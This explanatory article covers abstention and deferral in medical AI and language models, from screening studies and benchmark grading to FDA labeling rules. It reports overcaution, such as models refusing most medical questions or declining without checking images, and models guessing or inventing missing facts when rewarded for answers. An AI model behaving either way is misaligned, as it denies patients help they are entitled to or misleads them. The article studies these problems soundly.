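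People and models also tend to struggle with the same cases. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people online whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on every photograph. In the conditions that did not show the model's prediction, participants correctly classified 66% of the photographs the model would have gotten right, but only 51% of those it would have gotten wrong. The second figure is no better than guessing, though deferring those photographs still helped because the model would have gotten all of them wrong.

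A clinic can choose more carefully who receives a declined case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulates three experts who each know four of ten categories of photograph, and its algorithm learns to send pictures to the more suitable ones. But none of the experts knows one of the categories, so routing can't help with those pictures. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a live workflow in which two or three senior readers reviewed cases that only the AI flagged for recall. For the child, the clinic would need an arrangement with a pediatric eye specialist before the first child arrived.

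### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial medical product. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), by a team mostly from Google, presents CoDoC, a system that needs only the confidence score from the finished product. CoDoC learns from past cases for which it has the score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right at each score, and defers to the clinicians in the ranges where they do better. It also smooths these estimates across neighboring scores, because a range chosen from a handful of cancers could easily be due to chance.

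The table gives sensitivity and then specificity at three sites, with CoDoC set to reduce false alarms:

| Site | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British screening, two readers plus arbitration | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| New York hospital, one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| American community center, one reader | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 50.0%, 91.2% |

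The British test covered 25,856 women, and the number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Sensitivity in that test looks low because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including some that may not have been visible at screening. The New York sensitivities are based on about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would lower them by three points.

The community center's patients were new to the AI, so it is the most relevant site for patients outside the validated population. CoDoC performed better there than both the AI and the radiologists, but only after Dvijotham and colleagues tuned the deferral rule on local cases with known outcomes.

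In the tuberculosis test, CoDoC decided which of about 12,000 chest X-rays from Dhaka to leave to each of five commercial AI products and which to send to a radiologist. Specificity rose by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three products, with a radiologist reading the X-rays of one in every three or four patients. The other two products did not improve. To see whether a better rule could have helped them, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test cases themselves and defer up to ten separate ranges of scores. It still barely improved on those two products, which were already much better than the radiologists. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

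These results come from simulations using past readings, so they don't show how clinicians behave when they know a machine has passed them a case. CoDoC also has no measure of novelty, so it would treat a child's photograph the same as an adult's if both had the same confidence score.

### Local thresholds for head scans

Researchers working with Massachusetts General Hospital used the hospital's own scans to set thresholds for an AI that looks for bleeding and other serious abnormalities on head CT scans. Their method, conformal triage, was published in 2024 and sorts scans into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups. It limits the error rates of the high-risk and low-risk groups using binomial limits like those in the certificates for answered cases.

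The team used 3,000 scans to choose thresholds at which at least 90% of scans labeled high-risk should show an abnormality and at least 95% of those labeled low-risk should not. The program labeled 14% of other scans from the same collection as uncertain. It raised 8 false alarms on these other scans, compared with 233 for a single threshold that met the same standard for low-risk scans.

Part of that improvement came from raising fewer alarms overall. The published percentages imply that correct alarms fell from about 285 to about 150, so well over a hundred abnormal scans lost their high-risk label. If radiologists read the high-risk group first, many of those patients would wait longer. The hospital has to decide how soon someone reads the uncertain group.

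Local data also need accurate labels. The team tested the thresholds on another 827 scans from the hospital that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labeled, and the low-risk group missed its 95% target. The researchers attribute this to the routine labels used to set the thresholds, because some abnormalities were probably missing from them.

### How the wording of a deferral changes people's answers

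Bondi and colleagues' main question was what to tell people about a deferred case. Each participant judged 80 photographs, 20 with each kind of message. The two approximate figures are worked back from published averages:

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| Only its prediction | about 56% |
| Its prediction and the fact that it had deferred | about 59% |
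| Only the fact that it had deferred | 61.9% |

Participants did best when they knew the model had deferred but couldn't see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture, though they did not test this.

Showing people only the model's prediction, rather than no information, raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. At those rates, showing the prediction improves people's overall accuracy only if the model is right on more than 63% of deferred cases. The researchers had chosen photographs so that the model was right on half of them. It was right on 58% of all the photographs it deferred, so showing its predictions would probably have slightly lowered people's accuracy there too.

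A medical experiment found a less reassuring effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient could have any combination of the three. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the program hid all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place. These are the results for the conditions where the AI was wrong, or where the program would have hidden its prediction:

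| | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction hidden, with message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions did harm, as one would expect from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. Hiding them brought unneeded treatments back to about the usual level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, even though they had all been required to confirm beforehand that the abstention message implied no opinion. They may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, or focused on the conditions that had a visible prediction.

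The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the rise in missed treatments. But tiredness alone would not explain why unneeded treatments hardly changed. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, missed treatments rose by 2 points, compared with 13 for the rest. That suggests training could help, although the experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession.

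### A novelty score for users of health apps

Members of the public may have no training. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested models that classify skin lesions, lung sounds and the movements of people who may have Parkinson's disease. The models did badly on unfamiliar data. The skin model labeled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, and the lung model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from a different stethoscope.

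With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged all the face photographs and 98% of unrelated sounds. It flagged only 46% of the recordings from the other stethoscope and 10% of the photographs from a second skin-lesion collection.

The researchers then converted the novelty score into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, on which 95% of familiar inputs score at least 90. They showed 192 people online a series of invented results, with and without the score. High scores increased participants' trust in a result and low scores reduced it. The score had a moderate effect on trust and a smaller effect on willingness to make a medical decision.

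The name "confidence score" is misleading, because the number measures only how familiar a photograph is to the model. The model was 92% accurate on familiar photographs and 74% accurate on the second skin collection, yet about 90% of the photographs in that collection would have scored 90 or more. These high scores would have encouraged users to trust the model on photographs where it was less reliable. The study measured how participants felt about hypothetical results, so it can't show whether the score would lead to better decisions about their own health.

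### A hundred hard cases a day

If a program receives 500 cases a day and abstains on 20%, 100 go back to the staff. The 400 it handles tend to be the cases that take less time.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports reading times from a live program at 12 German sites. The software marked some exams "normal", left uncertain ones unmarked, and warned radiologists who were about to pass a highly suspicious one. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on exams marked normal and 67 seconds on the rest. At those speeds, reading all 500 cases would take 372 minutes and reading only the 100 harder ones would take 112, so staff who read 20% of the cases would still need 30% of the time. The true share could be different, because the "normal" label may have made radiologists read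 faster.

Staff will also make more mistakes per deferred case than their usual record suggests. Suppose an ophthalmologist is right about 97% of the 400 easy cases and 77% of the 100 hard ones, which the model defers. She would make 23 errors in the deferred cases, although her overall accuracy of 93% would suggest only seven.

Tiredness could add to this. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, where specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their system tracks the accuracy of an expert's recent answers and defers less when it drops. In tests with simulated experts, it did better than ordinary learning to defer, but a screening clinic may not learn for months whether a reading was correct. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models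 accuracy as a function of how many cases the person has already handled, so each deferral affects the next. This method doesn't need prompt feedback, but it assumes that fatigue follows a predictable curve.

Delays build up quickly if the threshold is set without considering staffing. If the model declines 100 cases each day and staff can read 90, there will be 200 unread cases after 20 working days.

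RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch breast-screening simulation in which AI decided alone only on the 38% of exams it scored as certain. Two radiologists read the other 62%. Cancer detection and recall rates stayed about the same. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so any delay would affect them more.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second of two human readers with AI in a study of 50,000 past British exams. The AI could not be used on 8.7% of the exams, including those of women with implants, which still needed two human readers. The AI also disagreed with the first reader more often than the human second reader had. At the center that sent only disagreements to arbitration, arbitrations rose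 from 891 to 2,158. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

The German figures may show automation bias. Among exams the software classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 exams (1.3 per 10,000) when at least one of them used the AI viewer, and 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) when neither did. Radiologists who could see the "normal" label may therefore have overlooked cancers that others would have caught. However, the numbers of cancers are small, and radiologists chose when to use the viewer. Overall, radiologists found more cancers in the AI group, 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

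In the British study, readers tended to err in the other direction. The AI and the first reader between them recalled 32% of the women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds, but arbitration reduced that share to 9%. The readers had some reason for doubt, since the AI often marked the wrong part of the breast. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* also found that readers were more skeptical of AI. The odds that second readers would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a person.

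Repeated needless flags could make such skepticism routine. In the earlier novelty detector example, 88% of flags were false, and staff who have dismissed dozens of them have little reason to study the next one. But people don't always ignore warnings that are mostly false. In the German program, only 9% of the warnings shown to radiologists led to a cancer diagnosis, yet radiologists accepted nearly half of them. Those warnings appeared in fewer than 1% of exams and marked a suspicious spot that the radiologist could check. A nurse who sees the flag "camera not on the tested list" can look for another camera, but she has nothing specific to check if the flag reads "unusual image".

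## Abstention in language models that accept any question

An eye-screening model takes one kind of picture and chooses between two answers, whereas a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes any text and can write anything in reply. Its developers may have measured its accuracy on thousands of exam questions, but those are a small and unrepresentative part of what it will receive. Users also ask about half-remembered symptoms and about pills they can describe only by color.

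The training data don't provide a usable boundary either. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) describes the data behind language models as diverse, nonspecific and often much larger than the data behind earlier medical software. Companies often keep the details secret, so outsiders can't measure how far a question lies from the training data. Even with full access, a novelty score would probably rate a question about a child's retina as familiar because the data touch on so many subjects, whether or not anyone had checked the model's answers to such questions.

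A product's declared scope may also be far narrower than the model's abilities. A bank's account assistant built on a general model may be able to explain a blood test. People also use general models beyond their declared scope. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that these models come with statements against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

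### Four reasons to decline

Suppose the eye clinic sets up a language model to answer patients' questions about screening. It could have four different reasons to decline:

1. The model does not know the answer. A patient asks how many people in her town have a rare eye disease.
2. Nobody could answer the question as put. A patient asks whether to stop taking "my tablets" before the test, without naming them.
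3. The request is outside the product's scope. A patient wants help with a tax return, which the model might do well.
4. The request is harmful. Somebody asks how to make a poison.

Developers usually train and test models separately on harmful requests, which matter here only when a safety filter stops a harmless question by mistake.

A confidence threshold may flag the question whose answer the model lacks. It can miss the question about tablets if the model guesses the missing detail with high confidence, and it doesn't test whether the tax return is within the assistant's purpose. Each case also needs a different reply. The assistant should point the first patient to another source, ask the second which tablets she takes, and tell the third what the assistant is for.

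### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining scores zero. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

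$$p - (1 - p)L$$

With no penalty, this is p, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers would score about one point on average, compared with zero for abstaining.

With a penalty, answering pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the grader sets:

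$$L = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% therefore need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the 3 as a 2.) This is Chow's rule again, with a loss of 1 − t for abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks and stating them in each question, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence compared with all the tests that reward guessing.

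The argument explains why models keep guessing after later training, but some gaps in their knowledge arise earlier. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Grading can reward the model for declining to answer when it lacks a fact, although it can't supply the fact.

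### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The team tested its proposal in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), using 4,326 short factual questions and four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

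The researchers then added a simple check in which each model answered every question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so using it would have lowered a model's rank on an ordinary leaderboard. When the questions stated a penalty, the check raised every model's score.

Small models responded to the wording of the prompt but hardly at all to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers a model learns), on 500 questions. Some prompts stated only the threshold. Others also told the model to reply with nothing but an answer or "I abstain". These are the average shares of questions on which the models abstained:

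| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line increased abstention by about 70 points, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly reduced it. A high abstention rate therefore does not show that a model abstains based on its chance of being right.

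Moon got better control by having a program outside the model apply the threshold. The program asked the model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and withheld the answer if the probability was too low. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, it answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions. However, when Moon set the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another that included many obscure subjects, the program did worse at the 75% threshold than if it had never answered. A language model's confidence score can become unreliable on new questions, just as a medical classifier's can on new patients.

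### Training on "I am unsure"

Developers can also train a model to express doubt. The difficulty is choosing the examples, because a question that one model can answer may be beyond another. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, choose them by what the model gets wrong:

1. Give the model a set of questions with known answers.
2. Put the questions it answers correctly in a "certain" group and the rest in an "uncertain" group.
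3. Write a training example for each question, consisting of the question, the correct answer and a follow-up asking whether the model is sure. The example ends with "I am sure" for the first group and "I am unsure" for the second.
4. Train the model further on these examples.

In use, the model gives an answer and then labels it as sure or unsure, so the program can withhold answers labeled unsure. A variant replaces the correct answer with a refusal during training.

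A lucky guess puts a question in the wrong group. In another version, the model therefore answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "unsure". This does not require knowing the right answers. This version ranked answers better than the original in 8 of 12 comparisons.

After training with the method, the largest model tested, with 13 billion parameters, declined 96% to 98% of the questions in three unanswerable sets. It declined 2% to 12% after ordinary training on the same material. However, a model that refused every question would have scored 100% on these sets. Results on answerable questions from new subject areas were mixed. On one collection, the method raised the 13-billion-parameter model's ranking score from 64 to 77 out of 100 but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 78 to 75.

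A model trained to follow stated thresholds can fail at thresholds it was not trained on, and its behavior can change with the wording of the prompt. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model with examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an untrained threshold of 30%, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to more than 90%. After training at four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it was still sensitive to wording.

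### Rewards for declining

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn high rewards. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, training encourages guessing, as benchmarks scored this way do, because a guess might earn a reward and abstaining can't. Developers can instead give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. Ideally, a fully trained model would then answer only when its probability of being right is above L/(1 + L).

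This can go wrong early in training, when most answers to hard questions are wrong and abstaining is the safest choice. Moon cites work in which models ended up always abstaining. Moon also cites work in which a single model responded only weakly to a penalty stated in its prompt, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well when the penalties were high.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer. Their reward adds a Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between stated confidence and the result. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

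$$y - (q - y)^2$$

If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% earns 0.20 on average and stating 60% earns 0.36. Stating the true probability, p, always earns the highest expected reward, which is p², so the model still gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report that training with this reward improved accuracy and calibration, whereas rewarding only correctness often damaged calibration on other kinds of problems. The method lets whoever sets the threshold decide when the model abstains, which suits a clinic where the downsides of abstaining may change.

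*Abstain-R1* (2026) also trains a model to follow a refusal with a clarification. That would be more useful than "I don't know" to the patient with the unnamed tablets.

### Classifiers for requests outside the scope

The tax return needs a different mechanism, because the model may be able to answer correctly. One option is to run a separate classifier before the model. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a widely used test for such classifiers. It contains 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, which are actions a user might want, such as transferring money or changing the language. Another 1,200 requests match none of the 150, such as "how are my sports teams doing".

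The researchers compared three approaches. The first adds an "out of scope" category to the 150, the second rejects requests on which the classifier has low confidence, and the third uses one classifier to decide whether a request is in scope and another to identify its intent. These are the results for BERT, an early language model:

| Approach | Accuracy on in-scope requests | Share of out-of-scope requests caught |
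|---|---|---|
| Extra category, 100 out-of-scope training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra category, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Two classifiers, 250 examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |

The system that caught the most out-of-scope requests caught 66% of them, with 90.9% accuracy on in-scope requests. More out-of-scope examples helped a lot, as more examples did for the dermatology classifier's rare conditions, but good ones were hard to get. Only about 69% of the requests that people wrote to be out of scope actually were.

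Developers of newer assistants can state the scope in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models given a specific purpose refused requests outside it, and found that even the strongest were far from reliable. Short additions to the prompt that directed the model back to its instructions or to the user's query substantially improved refusals without retraining.

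### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of questions that nobody could answer as put. It draws more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out a necessary fact or leave the user's meaning unclear. For example, one user states a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

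The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question. They also included answerable questions to catch models that declined too often. Another language model judged whether each reply counted as abstaining and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

In a test of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained ranged from nearly all on one dataset of unknown facts to almost none on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models did little better than small ones, and average abstention hardly changed across versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

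Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when questions were unanswerable. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the extra training had raised accuracy. When a question lacked a necessary fact, the reasoning models often invented it. Letting one of them reason longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat or fell.

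The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to act on the difference. If so, better training might help them decline to answer unsolvable problems without giving them new knowledge.

The grading argument is one explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models saved at successive stages of training and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. They suspect that such clear-cut rewards teach models to give definite answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both kinds of model without causing many more wrongful refusals.

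### Models of 2026

In tests, newer models differ widely in how often they abstain. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 robot instructions that the models should have declined, such as requests involving an object that wasn't there. The best of the six main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained 39% of the time. Within the GPT 5.4 family, models still abstained less often at higher reasoning effort.

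The models that *EarthRecord* (2026) tested in November did much better. They worked as agents, using tools to answer questions about changes in land from satellite images, and could always reply "insufficient evidence". The middle column below counts the runs in which that was the right reply. The last column shows how often models gave it when they should have been able to recognize the answer in the images:

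| Model | Correctly declined (of 36 runs) | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% |

The first two models come close to what a user would want, though this is based on few unanswerable cases. GPT-6 Astra seems to have abstained too soon. It typically declined after two tool calls, mostly without looking at an image.

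Declining often is not always a fault, as Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, inadvertently show. They gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic research, each with the option to abstain. The table covers four of the models when the right answer was among the options. The shares of right and wrong answers are worked back from published averages, so they and the scores are approximate:

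| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 58% | 42% | 0.58 | −0.69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 56% | 38% | 0.56 | −0.59 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 45% | 19% | 0.45 | −0.13 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 34% | 3% | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The penalty exactly reverses the ranking. Wilcox and colleagues count all of Astra's abstentions here as false because the right answer was available. But Astra was right about 92% of the time when it answered, so many of its abstentions may have been on questions it would have gotten wrong.

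The models did worse when no option was right. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 points on average. Astra still chose a wrong answer 26% of the time, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol 98%. No Arctic specialist reviewed the questions, so some of the official answers may be mistaken.

### A medical test with missing facts

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle incomplete information, which doctors often face when making decisions. They took multiple-choice questions from medical exams and used a language model to remove details needed for the answer. They then presented the full and shortened questions with and without an option to abstain. They measured uncertainty using conformal prediction sets built to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

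Adding an option to abstain increased models' uncertainty and their likelihood of abstaining much more than removing the key facts did. Part of that difference comes from the test format, since a model can't choose an option that isn't there and an extra option can make the prediction sets larger. Still, a safe medical assistant should respond strongly to a missing fact. Larger models, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step brought little improvement.

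Moon's small models and most of the models in the Arctic test declined at rates that depended heavily on the wording or on the model itself, and only weakly on whether there was a good reason to decline. A hospital testing an assistant should therefore give it matched pairs of questions, one with the necessary facts and one without, and check that it answers the first and declines the second.

### Over-refusal as measured

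Over-refusal means declining cases the system could have handled properly. Some models do this often with medical questions. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that a small version of Llama 3.1 refused 74% of the questions and told the user to see a medical professional, while several other models scored around 95% on the benchmark's general and emergency medicine sections. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions During the Initial Claude Fable 5 Deployment* cites a test on 250 neurosurgery exam questions with images, in which one model declined 102 and another none.

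Safety filters can add to the problem. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters screened for requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and sent them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Many ordinary health questions involve biology, so a filter this broad could catch some of them. The user would still get an answer, but from a model they had not chosen.

Refusals would do less harm if models mainly refused questions they were likely to get wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* found no significant correlation between how often models answered and how accurate they were, so a model is not necessarily reliable in a specialty where it often answers.

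How a patient phrases a question can also affect whether a model answers it. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, researchers asked models what number a word such as "likely" stood for in a medical setting. The models often declined to give one, although earlier research had found that patients want numbers. They declined more often when the condition was serious or the question sounded anxious.

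## What regulators require makers to declare

A hospital that tests an assistant with matched questions still needs to know the assistant's intended use and the population its maker tested it on. Laws in the United States and the European Union require makers of medical devices to supply some of this information. Makers must state what a product is for and how to use it safely, and from 2028 European law will require more detail about AI. These binding rules include no general requirement that the software itself recognize a patient outside its validated population and abstain.

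Makers must follow statutes and regulations. They can depart from guidance if they meet the law another way. Drafts and discussion papers only show what a regulator is considering.

### Directions for use in American law

In the United States, the basic duty comes from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is much older than medical AI. A maker may not sell a device unless its labeling gives adequate directions for use. Under FDA regulations, those directions must enable a layperson, or a licensed practitioner in the case of a prescription device, to use the product safely for its intended purpose.

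The Act also requires adequate warnings against use by children where that use may be dangerous to health. This would cover the nine-year-old if the maker of the eye-screening model knew that it often misread children's eyes. The maker's duty to her is less clear if nobody has tested the model on children, because there is then no evidence of whether using it on them is dangerous. Makers usually solve this by limiting the intended use to adults.

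FDA regulations define a product's intended use by the maker's objective intent, which the agency can infer from sales material and other statements as well as from the label. A maker that advertises a broader use than its label states therefore can't rely on the label to limit the intended use.

For some device types, FDA adds more specific rules called special controls. When it authorized IDx-DR in 2018, it created a category for retinal diagnostic software. Labels in this category must explain how to obtain good images, warn about factors that spoil them, and describe the patients and clinical setting in which the maker tested the product. They must also warn users not to screen for diseases outside the product's indications. The rules don't require the software to look for signs of other diseases, so this warning is the only protection they give the woman with the rare eye disease.

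All these duties fall on the maker. The Act leaves doctors free to use a legally marketed device for a purpose that the label does not mention. A clinic would therefore not break federal device law merely by running an adults-only model on a child.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

The general labeling rules do not mention training data or accuracy in different groups of patients. FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued in January, proposes how companies applying to sell devices that use AI could fill that gap. Its recommendations are not binding, and its pages are marked "Not for Implementation".

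Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing this document is among FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Even the final version will be guidance, in which FDA uses "should" for recommendations, not requirements.

These are the parts of the recommended label that bear most directly on the validated population, with examples for the hypothetical eye-screening model:

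| Subject | What the label should cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compatible equipment, how to acquire the data, and what happens if some are missing | The one tested camera and the pictures needed of each eye |
| Development data | Sources, sites, sample size, demographics, and how experts set the correct answers | The number and ages of the adults, and who graded their photographs |
| Performance | The test data, and accuracy with confidence intervals | Sensitivity and specificity in the maker's trial |
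| Subgroups | Results by patient traits, disease severity, site and equipment | Results for people over 65 and for borderline disease |
| Limitations | All limitations known to the maker | No testing on children |
| Installation | How to make sure that a site's data suit the product | Which field in the clinic's records holds the date of birth |

The last row matters because two systems can use the same name for different information. In FDA's example, a field called "sex" may hold sex at birth in a hospital's records and self-reported sex in the maker's data. A program checking its declared limits could then apply a correct rule to a value that doesn't mean what the rule assumes.

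The FDA wants makers to list limitations that are too minor for a formal warning. Its example is a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. If the model suggests that form as a diagnosis, the doctor should know how little data supports the suggestion. This disclosure helps less when a patient's disease is not among the model's answers, because nothing on the screen would prompt the doctor to think of the limitation.

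The draft also covers the evidence behind the label. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. A single site is usually not enough to represent the intended patients, and FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. A maker that relies on foreign data should explain how those patients and their medical care compare with those in the United States.

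A maker that claims a particular level of performance in a subgroup should study enough of those patients to support the claim statistically. Without such a claim, "reasonable numbers" of them are enough. If the product performs poorly in a subgroup, FDA may narrow the declared population for which the maker can sell it.

The FDA also tells applicants to use the word "validation" only for evidence that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, not for training and tuning a model.

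### A sample model card

The draft includes a suggested model card, which makers can put in the label or in the public summary of their application. It has entries for patient groups poorly represented in the data, known failure modes, and known circumstances in which the product's inputs will not match the data behind it. The last entry comes close to describing cases outside the validated population. FDA does not require a card and says makers should not treat its example as a template.

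The draft also contains a completed card for an invented product that looks for "Disease X" in electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The product is for patients over 22 whose ECGs come from any of four compatible machines. Its invented validation study covered 25,000 patients at five health systems.

Even this example of good practice leaves gaps between the population declared and the population studied. The indications for use don't exclude people with pacemakers, although the study did. A doctor would have to find the exclusion further down the card and work out that nobody had tested the product on such patients.

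The card warns that performance in people under 40 may not be fully characterized because they made up only 10% of the study, or 2,500 people. It has no similar warning about Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who made up 0.3%, or about 75 people. If 20% of them had the disease, as in the study overall, their sensitivity of 83.6% would be based on about 15 patients, and its 95% confidence interval would run from below 60% to above 95%. FDA left placeholders for the intervals in its fictional subgroup tables, but a real maker following the draft would print them, and a reader who knew how to interpret them would see how uncertain the estimate was.

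The invented software has some ability to abstain. It checks the quality of each recording and returns an error message if the recording fails. The card also identifies the risk that somebody will use the product on an unsupported population or with unsupported equipment. It lists testing and labeling as the controls for the product's risks, but does not mention checking the patient's age or whether they have a pacemaker.

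### When a built-in check hides the hard cases

Adding an input check can make a product look more accurate than it is. In an appendix on testing, FDA describes two phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model, one with a stricter image-quality check than the other. The stricter app may score better only because it rejects pictures that are good enough to read but hard to diagnose.

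Suppose each app receives 1,000 photographs, and the model gets 95% of 900 easy ones and half of 100 hard ones right. The lenient app answers them all and gets 905 right, or 90.5%. The strict app rejects 80 of the hard ones as "low quality" and gets 865 of the remaining 920 right, or 94%.

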